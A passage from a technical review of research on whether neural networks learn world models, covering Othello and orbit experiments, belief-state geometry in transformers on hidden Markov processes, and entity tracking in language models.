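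$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big],$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big].$$

R-IB measures how often histories that end in the same state agree, and D-IB measures how often histories that end in different states disagree. The two histories that end on floor 2 agree in three copies out of four, so R-IB is 0.75. Pairs that end on different floors disagree in three cases out of eight, so D-IB is 0.375.

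Even a perfect learner would give two floors the same answer half the time, because their coin tosses match half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The example's rescaled scores are 0.5 and 0.75. As with compression and distinction, neither score is enough on its own, since a network that always answers 0 gets a perfect R-IB and one that answers at random gets a perfect D-IB.

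### Results on a line and on Othello

The line of positions, which Vafa and colleagues call a lattice, works like the lift with an extra "stay" token. They trained five kinds of network on it and on 20 million Othello games. Four of these (RNN, LSTM, Mamba and Mamba-2) read one token at a time and update a running summary, while the fifth, a transformer, can look back at every earlier token. All five predicted legal moves at least 99.2 percent of the time in Othello and every time on the five-position line.

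The table gives each score first for a network that starts from random weights, then for one that has already learned to predict the next token.

| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346 → 0.574 | 0.749 → 0.803 | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.456 → 0.782 | 0.718 → 0.921 | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.268 → 0.483 | 0.742 → 0.677 | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 |
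| Mamba | 0.260 → 0.571 | 0.771 → 0.866 | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 → 0.617 | 0.785 → 0.864 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 |

On the line, pretraining makes every network's predictions follow the state more closely, but the transformer scores lowest of the five pretrained networks. Scores are high when the line has two or three positions and fall as Vafa and colleagues add more. On Othello, pretraining lowers D-IB for every network, and the transformer's R-IB does not improve, staying at about 0.70. By these measures, learning Othello made the transformer worse at learning new rules about the board.

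The choice of test sequences may make the untrained transformer look better than it is. Vafa and colleagues used 210 ten-move openings that all fill the same ten squares, so that a network could not tell them apart by which squares appear. But the 2,100 test inputs also include the shorter beginnings of these openings. About nine in ten random pairs of inputs differ in length, so a network could tell most boards apart by counting moves, without tracking disc colours.

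The scores also depend on how many labelled examples the network gets. When the number of examples increased from 10 to 500, the pretrained transformer's R-IB score fell from 0.862 to 0.578, and its D-IB score rose from 0.363 to 0.853.

### Merging states that allow the same moves

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group together states that allow the same next moves. Next-token training rewards a network for predicting which moves are legal now, and two different boards can have the same set of legal moves.

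To test this, they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. The pretrained transformer scored 0.458 on pairs of Othello boards with the same moves and 0.625 on pairs with different moves. On the line, where all the middle positions allow the same moves, it scored 0.626 and 0.710. The other four networks also scored lower on pairs with the same moves in both settings.

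Similarity between states could produce part of this gap. On a line of five positions, the three middle positions allow the same moves, and they are on average closer to one another than pairs that allow different moves. A network that blurred neighbouring positions would therefore also have a lower D-IB for pairs with the same moves. Pairs of Othello boards with identical legal moves may likewise share more discs than other pairs.

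In a second experiment, Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned from one million games and fine-tuned them to output the full board. The Mamba networks often got some squares wrong, but many of their incorrect boards allowed exactly the same moves as the true ones. The networks seem to have recovered little more of the board than they needed to find the legal moves. Some errors would leave the legal moves unchanged by chance, so a comparison with boards containing the same number of random errors would make this evidence stronger.

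But the best Manhattan networks kept nearly all intersections distinguishable even though they grouped them by legal turns, so a network can represent such states as similar without losing the difference between them. The inductive bias probe may mainly measure which differences a network can most easily use when it has few examples.

### Does a low score mean the state is missing?

The probe fine-tunes the network's weights, which might overwrite a state representation that was there before. If this happened gradually, the scores should get worse with more fine-tuning. But between 50 and 500 updates, the transformer's R-IB only went from 0.712 to 0.714 and its D-IB from 0.619 to 0.629. The first few updates could still have overwritten the representation. Training only a readout on a frozen copy of the network would rule that out.

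Vafa and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that how a model adapts matters more than what its activations contain, because people use such models as starting points for new tasks. They also mention the familiar problem that linear probes can't show which information a network uses.

The coin-toss labels are a more serious problem for the Othello results. Two boards that differ by one disc are no more likely to share a label than any other two boards. A network that represented all 64 squares perfectly would probably still give two such boards similar answers after seeing only 100 examples. This is a reasonable way to generalise, but it would lower the network's D-IB.

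Results on less arbitrary tasks suggest the opposite. Vafa and colleagues trained the networks to judge which colour had more discs, whether Black had more discs in the top or the bottom half of the board, and whether Black had more discs along the edges. Pretraining on move prediction improved accuracy on all three tasks for all five kinds of network. The transformer's accuracy rose from 75.4 to 95.6 percent on the first task, from 85.5 to 96.5 on the second and from 96.7 to 99.6 on the third.

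Vafa and colleagues conclude that networks with better probe scores do better on these tasks, citing correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 with the ratio

$$\frac{\text{R-IB}}{1-\text{D-IB}}.$$

But these correlations appear without a plus or minus sign, and the published scores imply that a higher ratio goes with lower accuracy. Pretraining lowered the ratio and improved accuracy for four of the five kinds of network. The untrained RNN has by far the highest ratio, about 23, because its D-IB is almost perfect, yet it has the lowest accuracy on two of the three tasks. So in Othello, a low probe score is poor evidence that a network will do badly on new tasks about the board.

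### Predicting orbits

For the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They recorded positions at intervals of either a week or six months and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that each position became a pair of tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens for 25 passes.

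Its predictions on new solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means predictions account for all the variation. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

In Newton's account, the state of a planet and its sun consists of their masses, relative position and relative velocity. These quantities are continuous, so two orbits almost never share the same state. Vafa and colleagues adapted the probe by fine-tuning the network on linear functions of the state and measuring how similar its answers were for different orbits. They compared its answers with those of an "oracle", a simple model given the true state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

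They also fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law gives its size as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. For the planets of the real solar system, the network received the true force at 1 percent of the points and predicted the rest poorly. An oracle that matched each point to the two labelled points with the most similar states did well.

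In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the size of the force in about 10,000 solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit the data, to describe the network's predictions. They did this for five samples of 1,000 points, which they call galaxies. Two of the formulas were

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \quad\text{and}\quad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right).$$

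None of the five equations resembled Newton's law, and three did not contain the distance. The same program recovered Newton's law all five times when it was given the oracle's predictions.

Vafa and colleagues interpret this as the network using a different law for each sample. But the samples are random draws from the same test data, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. If those predictions follow no simple formula, a search for one can easily return a different formula each time. The results therefore show that the network did not learn the correct force law, but they don't show that it uses several laws.

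### General language models on the same problem

In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues tested three general language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not fine-tune these models, so they put the examples in the prompt. For each of five solar systems, the prompt listed 450 positions of a planet, with the sun at the origin, and gave the size of the force at 10 of them. It called these numbers "outcomes" without saying that they were forces. The models could reason at any length before filling in the rest.

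Within one solar system the masses don't change, so the force times the squared distance is constant, and a single labelled point is enough to work out all the others. In the sample prompt that Vafa and colleagues published, this product is 0.02118 at the first labelled point and 0.02119 at the second. Most of the predictions were still poor, and the formulas fitted to them contained one of the masses but not the distance.

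Those formulas are weak evidence about what the models did. In the sample system, the force changes by only about a tenth over the whole sequence, but it can differ much more between systems. Because each system has its own masses, a formula containing only a mass can fit those differences fairly well. The test was also small, and current models are much stronger than the three it covered.

Panchekha, in *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, describes a harder, informal test of ChatGPT Pro. He simulated 30 years of observations of the sun, a planet like Mars and a reference star as seen from a moving planet, then told ChatGPT that the numbers came from a "nanocircuit". After 67 minutes, ChatGPT had tried a model in which both planets circle the sun, but it had not found that the orbits were ellipses. Panchekha says he may have made the problem too hard by hiding that the measurements were angles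 on a sphere. He reports a single run and gives no date or model version.

### What positions can reveal about masses and forces

A network that learns only from positions may have no way to learn some of the quantities in Newton's account. Force equals mass times acceleration, so for a planet of mass $m_2$,

$$m_2\, a = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = G\,\frac{m_1}{r^2}.$$

In the main simulations, planets do not affect one another and the sun hardly moves, so a planet's mass cancels out of its equation of motion, and a light planet and a heavy one on the same orbit produce identical sequences. No network could infer the planet's mass from these sequences, yet the mass is part of the state that the probe tests for.

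This explains some of the failure but not all of it. In the test on the real solar system, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that the largest in each sequence was 1, which removes the masses. In the larger test, they provided the true force at two points in every system, leaving only the distance to account for.

They trained another transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with similar masses, recording positions relative to each pair's centre of mass. The ratio of the bodies' distances from the centre gives the ratio of their masses, and the time they take to complete an orbit gives the sum of the masses. The fitted formula was still wrong, with the force proportional to $m_1/e^r$.

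Experiments in other physical settings support the idea that a network learns the quantities its training task rewards. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the results of actions from several kinds of sensor data. They could decode the stiffness of objects from a network's activations when the network had to predict touch, but not when it received touch only as an input.

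### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the training choices that kept the orbit network from learning Newton's law. They first examined the coordinate tokens. Each bin starts with a random vector, so before training the network has no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe on the learned vectors recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. When plotted using these vectors, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds.

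Smaller experiments on waves in one dimension showed how the quality of this map depends on the number of bins $V$ and the amount of training data $D$:

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}.$$

By this formula, a grid with ten times as many bins needs about 14 times as much data to give an equally good map. Using vectors with more than eight dimensions helped little.

Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker" because the network needs distances to compute a force, but that seems too strong. The network predicts positions very accurately, so it must recover small differences in location somewhere, perhaps in later layers or in a form that a linear probe cannot read. A poor map at the input could still make the force harder to learn from a few examples.

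The simplest remedy is to use coordinates instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that build up when a network predicts from its own earlier predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off. They added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct such errors. With the right amount of noise, coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tried.

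These changes did not produce Newton's law. When the network had 100 past positions as input, its activations encoded the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998), but encoded the force less accurately (about 0.9). When it had only the last two positions, the $R^2$ was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

Two positions are enough because they give the planet's location and velocity. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is roughly

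$$\mathbf r_{t+1} \approx 2\,\mathbf r_t - \mathbf r_{t-1} + \Delta t^2\,\mathbf a(\mathbf r_t),$$

where $\mathbf a$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A network with only two positions cannot trace out the ellipse, so it has to compute something close to the acceleration.

The same equation weakens the claim that the network discovered forces. It can be rearranged to give the acceleration as a weighted sum of the two positions the network receives and the one it predicts. By the standard in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, such a representation is hardly emergent, because a simple function can nearly compute it from the input and output. Liu and colleagues also used only linear probes and did not edit the activations to see whether predictions changed.

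Their solution may not transfer to the original data either. They gave every sun the same mass, but the suns' masses in the original simulations differ by up to a factor of ten. A network can't estimate a sun's mass from two positions, because it needs at least one acceleration, which takes three positions to calculate. A six-month step is also far too long for the approximation to work on a planet like the Earth, which covers half its orbit in that time.

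Liu and colleagues suspect that a Newtonian network would do better in situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this. On ordinary orbits, the network with the longer context predicted more accurately, because fitting a curve to many positions reduces the effect of errors in a few of them.

The Keplerian network arguably represents the state too. When the sun's mass is fixed, the ellipse, the planet's current place on it and the direction of travel determine every later position. These quantities describe the same state as position and velocity, but in a different form. The line and Othello versions of the probe don't depend on the form, since they test only whether two states are the same. The orbit version uses linear functions of Newton's quantities, so it favours networks that store the state in those terms. A network could therefore represent an orbit coherently and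 still do badly on this test.

### Building in more structure

Other work goes further than limiting what a network can see and builds physical structure into the network. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (2026) reports that networks without this structure often drifted off course in long simulations and failed when the researchers changed physical parameters, such as those that set the strength of a force. Adding general constraints on how energy behaves made the remaining laws learnable from data and kept long simulations stable. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data using a network with his laws of motion built in.

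Transformers may need less help with simpler physics. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes transformers trained on oscillators, such as a weight on a spring. Tests that included interventions indicated that these networks compute the matrix exponential, the method physicists use. For an oscillator with fixed properties, this means multiplying the current position and velocity by one fixed matrix to get the next ones. The physicists' method is therefore also a very simple way to predict the next step, whereas for an orbit the network can predict accurately by using the ellipse instead.

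## Hidden Markov processes: from synthetic tokens towards natural text

In Othello, chess and street navigation, the moves so far determine the state exactly, but ordinary text often leaves it uncertain. A reader halfway through a detective story can't know who the murderer is, so the most useful record is a list of suspects with a probability for each. Researchers study this kind of uncertainty with hidden Markov models, which generate artificial token sequences from a state that never appears in them.

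### Belief states

A hidden Markov model has a set of hidden states and a matrix $T^{(x)}$ for each token $x$. Row $i$, column $j$ of this matrix gives the probability that a source in state $i$ produces $x$ and moves to state $j$. Unlike in a deterministic automaton, the same state and token can lead to several next states, so someone who sees only the tokens usually can't tell which state the source is in.

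The best such an observer can do is to keep a belief state, which gives each hidden state a probability based on the tokens so far. "Belief" is a technical term here and implies nothing about a mind. If the row of probabilities $\eta$ is the current belief, the belief after token $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. This is Bayes' rule. The top line combines the old belief with the new evidence, and the bottom line rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

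Take a source with two states, A and B. In A it always produces a 1, and half the time it then moves to B. In B it either produces a 1 and stays or produces a 0 and returns to A, with equal probability. Its matrices are

$$T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the observer starts with the belief $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and sees a 1. The top line of the formula gives $(\tfrac14, \tfrac12)$. These numbers add up to $\tfrac34$, the probability of seeing a 1, and dividing them by their sum gives the new belief, $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$. A second 1 leads to $(\tfrac14, \tfrac34)$ and a third to $(\tfrac15, \tfrac45)$. A 0 at any point leads to $(1, 0)$, because the source produces a 0 only when it returns to A.

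Predicting a sequence can require keeping track of many more states than generating it. Even when a source has only two hidden states, a predictor may need to distinguish an unlimited number of different beliefs about which state the source is in.

### Why the next token is not enough

Two beliefs can give the same probabilities for the next token and still differ about what comes later. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a source that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who joins partway through and sees "01" can work out that the random digit comes next. One who sees "10" can't tell whether the 1 or the 0 was the random digit. In both cases the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if it is 0, the token after that must be 0 for the first observer and 1 for the second.

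A model that treated "01" and "10" as the same state would predict the next token just as well but make mistakes on the one after. Training on next-token prediction therefore somewhat favors distinguishing between states that allow the same next token. The argument is weaker for transformers, which can look up earlier tokens again, and Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is less informative about what transformers have to store.

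### The shape of beliefs in small transformers

To find out what transformers do store, Shai and colleagues trained small ones, with four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers, on sequences of ten tokens from known sources. One source, Mess3, has three states and three tokens. At each step it has a 90 percent chance of staying in its current state, and otherwise moves to one of the other two. It then produces the token that matches the resulting state 85 percent of the time.

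A belief about three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. The correct beliefs for Mess3 sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's final activations to these beliefs, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the map on 20 percent of the inputs and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every point to the middle of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce fractals from arbitrary activations.

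Mess3 can't show whether the network represents anything beyond the next token. If $p_A$ is the believed probability of state A, the source's matrices imply that the next token is A with probability

$$0.114 + 0.659\, p_A.$$

The same holds for the other two states, so the belief is a stretched and shifted copy of the next-token probabilities. A network that represented only those probabilities would produce the same picture.

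Another source in the study, RRXOR, avoids this problem. It produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Its sequences lead to 36 beliefs, many of which share the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations followed the distances between beliefs ($R^2$ of 0.95) much more closely than the distances between next-token predictions (0.31), so the network had kept differences between beliefs that didn't affect next-token probabilities.

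This geometry appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers. They suggest that a network can drop such differences before its last layer, which only has to produce the next token. They also cite a transformer, built by hand by another researcher, that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing beliefs linearly, so a linear form isn't inevitable.

Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network updates its beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, took up that question with transformers trained on versions of Mess3. Bayes' rule works one token at a time, whereas attention combines all earlier tokens at once. They found that attention computes approximately

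$$\pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the belief before any tokens, $z_s$ is the token at position $s$ and $S_d$ is the current hidden state. Each past token adds its own correction, as if it were the only token the network had seen. In one version of Mess3, the corrections shrink by a factor of 0.55 with each step back, so a token five steps further back counts for about 5 percent as much. The learned attention weights followed this decay and hardly depended on which tokens were present.

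The sum forms a fractal that differs from the correct one, and the rest of the layer then reshapes it into the correct beliefs. Like Othello-GPT, this network computes the state from all the tokens in parallel instead of stepping through the sequence.

Card games are a less artificial test, because players can't see one another's cards. *Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) trained a GPT-2-style model on more than two million synthetic poker hands. A nonlinear probe identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair, about 98 percent of the time, and a linear probe about 80 percent. But the rank depends only on visible cards, so the nonlinear probe may have partly computed it rather than read it from the model. The player's chance of winning also depends on hidden cards, and the probe's estimates of it had a correlation of only 0.59 with the simulated values,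 accounting for about 35 percent of the variation.

### One belief for each hidden process

A belief about many things at once quickly becomes too large to store. Suppose two copies of the two-state source run side by side, and each token stands for a pair of digits. There are four joint states, so a full belief takes three numbers (the fourth probability follows from the others). But if the sources are independent, one number for each is enough. After the pair "1, 1", the belief about each source is $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$, and multiplying gives the joint probabilities $\tfrac19$, $\tfrac29$, $\tfrac29$ and $\tfrac49$.

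The saving grows rapidly with the number of processes. For $N$ processes with three states each, a joint belief needs $3^N - 1$ dimensions and separate beliefs need $2N$. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether transformers learn joint or separate beliefs. They combined three Mess3 processes with two others whose hidden state is also a list of three numbers, and gave each combination of outputs its own token. The resulting vocabulary had 432 tokens, and nothing in a token itself showed that it stood for five outputs. A joint representation would vary in 242 dimensions, and a factored one, with a separate belief for each process, would vary in 10.

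The network learned the factored form. Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to account for 95 percent of the variation in its activations. After training, 11 were enough, compared with 135 for the correct joint beliefs. The main network was only 120 dimensions wide, too narrow for the joint form, but networks 480 dimensions wide gave similar results.

The researchers tested whether the five beliefs occupied separate parts of the activation space by varying one process at a time and holding the others fixed. The five sets of activations took up a total of 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled. The two totals would be equal if the sets shared no directions, so the small difference means that the subspaces are nearly at right angles to one another. A network arranged this way can change one belief with little effect on the others, whereas the crowded directions in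 the Manhattan network interfered with each other.

A separate belief about each process is enough as long as each token provides evidence about each process separately. This can be true even when the processes influence one another. In one experiment, each process in a chain depended on the outputs of those before it. The tokens revealed those outputs, so the network didn't have to track the processes jointly and needed only about 10 dimensions.

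Noise breaks this condition. Suppose a faulty channel sometimes replaces a token with a random one, and an observer of the two-state sources sees "0, 0". If the token is genuine, both sources have just returned to A, but if it is noise, it carries no information about either. Learning that one source was in A would therefore make the token more likely to be genuine, and the other source more likely to have been in A too. Two separate beliefs can't represent this correlation, so a network that keeps only those will predict less accurately.

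Shai and colleagues trained networks with up to half of the tokens randomised. At every noise level, the activations collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred updates. With low noise they stayed near 10, but with high noise they later spread into more dimensions and predictions improved. The researchers conclude that transformers are biased towards factored representations even when these are less accurate. Another possible explanation is that networks learn separate beliefs first because these remove most of the error.

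As with Mess3, each belief about one of these processes corresponds exactly to the probabilities of that process's next output. The experiment therefore shows how a network arranges its predictions about several processes, but not whether it keeps differences between beliefs that affect only later outputs.

If large language models factor their beliefs this way, it would help explain how they could track many things at once. A full joint belief for a board game or natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. But all the evidence so far comes from small networks trained on synthetic tokens.

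### A hidden variable planted in text

Nobody knows the hidden states of natural text, so there is no correct belief to compare a network with. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) avoids this problem by adding a hidden variable to text that a language model writes.

The teacher, which wrote the text, was Google's open-weight Gemma-2-2B. Jerpelea took eight unrelated directions in its activations from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of them active at once. As the teacher wrote each token, a program added one of the eight directions to its residual stream. The added direction followed a hidden Markov chain arranged in a ring. At each token it stayed the same with 95 percent probability and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours, so each direction lasted about 20 tokens on average.

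The resulting text looks like rough web writing. In one excerpt, a game "will keep a relaxing feeling with a definite imperative aim". Jerpelea generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each and trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer, the student, only on these documents.

The correct belief comes from an ideal observer that has access to both the teacher and the ring. After each token $x_t$, its belief in state $j$ is

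$$b_t(j) \propto \sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\, T_{ij}\, P_j(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, and $P_j$ is the probability the teacher gives the token when direction $j$ is active. Even this observer names the active direction only 76.2 percent of the time, because each token carries little evidence.

A linear map from the student's activations at its best layer recovered the observer's beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.49. The map's most probable state was the true one 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing. The student had no access to the teacher, so this is a substantial share of what was possible.

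Two controls show where that performance comes from. A student trained on text without added directions did not recover the beliefs, although it guessed the active direction correctly more often than chance. The directions are ordinary features of Gemma's language, so the student had probably already encountered them in plain text. The other control used text with the same eight directions and the same average duration, but the active direction could change to any of the other seven. Tested on the ring documents, this student reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52 percent.

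Most of the result therefore comes from recognising which direction is active, and only the difference of 0.08 reflects knowledge of the ring. Knowing the ring should not help identify the active direction before the first change of direction in a document, and the two students did perform equally well in that stretch.

### The order of the ring

Jerpelea also asked whether the student represents the eight states themselves in a ring. Averaging its activations over all tokens written in each state gave eight points, which appeared in the right order in a two-dimensional plot. But this could be an artefact, because just after a change from state 2 to state 3, the activations may still contain traces of state 2. The average for each state would then include a little of its neighbours, which would be enough to produce a ring.

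When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first change, the ring disappeared from the plot. A more sensitive test looked for it in other dimensions by fitting each average $\mu_i$ with

$$\mu_i \approx u \cos\frac{2\pi i}{8} + v \sin\frac{2\pi i}{8},$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the directions that best trace out a circle. This fit accounted for 38 percent of the variation between the averages at layer 11. There are 2,520 ways to arrange eight states in a ring, and the true order fitted better than all the others. For both control students it ranked near the middle.

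The ranking is strong evidence that the student learned something about the order, but the effect is modest. Eight averages can vary in seven dimensions and a circle uses two of them, so the average fit across all possible orders explains two sevenths of the variation, or 29 percent.

The order may also come from the student's beliefs. A student that has learned the ring should give the two neighbouring states some probability in case the direction has just changed, even before the first change. Averaging over such beliefs would again place neighbours closer together. Jerpelea didn't edit the activations, so we also don't know whether the student uses the ring when it predicts. The experiment covers one planted variable, one teacher and a small student, so it doesn't show that large models track the hidden variables of ordinary language.

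### Beliefs about numbers in a prompt

A pretrained language model can also form beliefs about a source that appears only in the prompt, such as the layout of a graph or the distribution behind a list of numbers. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) studies the second case in Llama-3.2-1B, an open-weight model from Meta with about one billion parameters. Each prompt contained whole numbers from 0 to 999, drawn from a normal distribution with a chosen mean and standard deviation. The model has a separate token for each of these numbers, so its next-token probabilities directly show the distribution it predicts. After about 100 numbers, that distribution closely matched the true one.

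The researchers then compared the model's activations for different distributions. As the mean rose from 300 to 700 with the spread fixed at 100, the activations moved along a smooth curve. Changing the spread with the mean fixed at 500 produced another curve. Linear probes distinguished nine means with 87 percent accuracy at the earliest layer and 99 percent at the last. But a probe trained to separate two neighbouring means worked poorly on means further away, because the direction that separates neighbouring means changes along the curve. Other models from the Llama, LFM and OLMo families showed similar shapes.

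In another test, the mean jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predicted mean soon followed, while its predicted spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. This differs greatly from an ideal observer that assumes a single fixed distribution. After 300 numbers from the new source, such an observer would still predict a mean of about

$$\frac{1000 \times 300 + 300 \times 700}{1300} \approx 392.$$

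The model's response may still be reasonable, since an observer that allowed for sudden changes would also discard old numbers quickly. The model adapted faster when the source repeatedly switched back and forth.

Sarfati and colleagues also edited the activations, moving those for a mean of 300 in a straight line towards those for 700. When the predicted mean reached 500, the predicted spread was far above 100. Moving the activations along the curve also shifted the mean but kept the spread much closer to 100. The researchers conclude that a single direction is often a poor description of what a model represents.

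This is easier to reconcile with the linear belief geometry of small transformers than it may seem. In the Mess3 triangle, the midpoint between two corners represents uncertainty between two states. If an observer thought means of 300 and 700 equally likely, its predictions would have a mean of 500 and a spread of

$$\sqrt{100^2 + 200^2} \approx 224.$$

A straight-line edit may therefore make the model uncertain between two distributions, while points along the curve correspond to confident predictions of the means in between. If so, the predictions after a straight-line edit should have two peaks, one near 300 and one near 700.

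The edits also provide little evidence about how the model uses a belief in later computation, because the researchers made them in the last layer, where only the conversion into next-token probabilities remains. The mean and spread are visible in those probabilities, so the experiment has the same limitation as Mess3. Its numerical prompts are far simpler than the uncertain situations that most text describes.

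### Searching a language model for triangles

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for belief states in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, a large language model, as it processed ordinary web pages. Levinson grouped the directions found by a sparse autoencoder by how closely related they were, then selected 13 groups whose activity seemed to fill a triangle or a tetrahedron, as beliefs about three or four hidden states would.

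Such a shape can arise without the model representing a belief if each direction covers a different part of the shape. Levinson therefore tested whether a token's position within the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single direction in the group. Five of the 13 groups passed for positions near the corners, in the interior, or both. None of the three comparison groups, made from randomly chosen directions, passed for either kind of position.

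Three random comparison groups are too few for a firm conclusion. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, and five of the 16 groups passed, all three random groups would still fail about 30 percent of the time. A position within the shape also combines information from several directions, so it could beat any single direction without representing a belief.

Only one group also gave a promising result when Levinson edited the activations. Its corners seemed to represent text in the first, second and third person. Pushing activations towards a corner produced matching text 42 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the best random group. But the promising group's predictive advantage appeared only near the corners, not in the interior, where the model would be uncertain and a belief state should matter most. Levinson calls the findings preliminary because the hidden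 states behind web pages are unlabelled, so there are no correct beliefs to check the shapes against.

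## Objects and people in text: state assembled when a question is asked

Board games and street routes have a fixed set of places, and every token is a move. Ordinary text brings in its own people and objects, and a reader has to work out where they are from what happens to them. Researchers call this entity tracking. They often test it with short stories about boxes, such as this one:

> The key is in Box 1, the lamp and the cup are in Box 2, and the coin is in Box 3. Put the spoon into Box 1. Remove the cup from Box 2. Move the coin from Box 3 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the ...

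The state is the contents of all the boxes, and each instruction changes it.

| After | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opening | key | lamp, cup | coin |
| Putting in the spoon | key, spoon | lamp, cup | coin |
| Removing the cup | key, spoon | lamp | coin |
| Moving the coin | key, spoon, coin | lamp | empty |

A model could keep this table up to date as it reads. It could also wait until the question names Box 1, then look back for the sentences that mention that box. Both methods give the right answer here, so the answer alone doesn't show which one a model uses.

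### Early evidence

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for such a record in two early language models, BART and T5. The texts described seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gave instructions to pour, drain or mix the liquids. A linear probe recovered the exact final contents of about 75 percent of the beakers.

They also edited T5's activations. They took two texts that began the same way, but a different beaker was drained in each. They then copied the activations for the second beaker from the text where it was drained into the other text. With this edit, T5 generated next instructions that fit both beakers being empty 75 percent of the time, compared with at most 38 percent without it.

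Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, showed that the probe's success came almost entirely from easy cases. In 63 percent of cases the beaker's contents were the same as at the start, and in many others the beaker was empty, which a single "drain" instruction can reveal. In the remaining 12 percent, the probe was right only 3 percent of the time. The edit doesn't provide evidence about these harder cases, because it also used beakers that one instruction had emptied.

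Kim and Schuster designed the box stories to avoid such shortcuts. Each story has seven boxes, random everyday objects and up to 12 instructions, and an answer counts only if it lists exactly the right objects. They reported accuracy by the number of instructions that affected the box being asked about, because a model can describe an untouched box by copying the opening description. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, mostly repeated the boxes' opening contents. A GPT-3.5 model still listed a box's full contents correctly more than a quarter of the time after seven changes to that box.

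Kim and Schuster suggested that training on large amounts of computer code had helped the GPT-3.5 models track entities, since writing a program requires keeping track of its variables. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) provided supporting evidence from open-weight models.

### Looking for a running record

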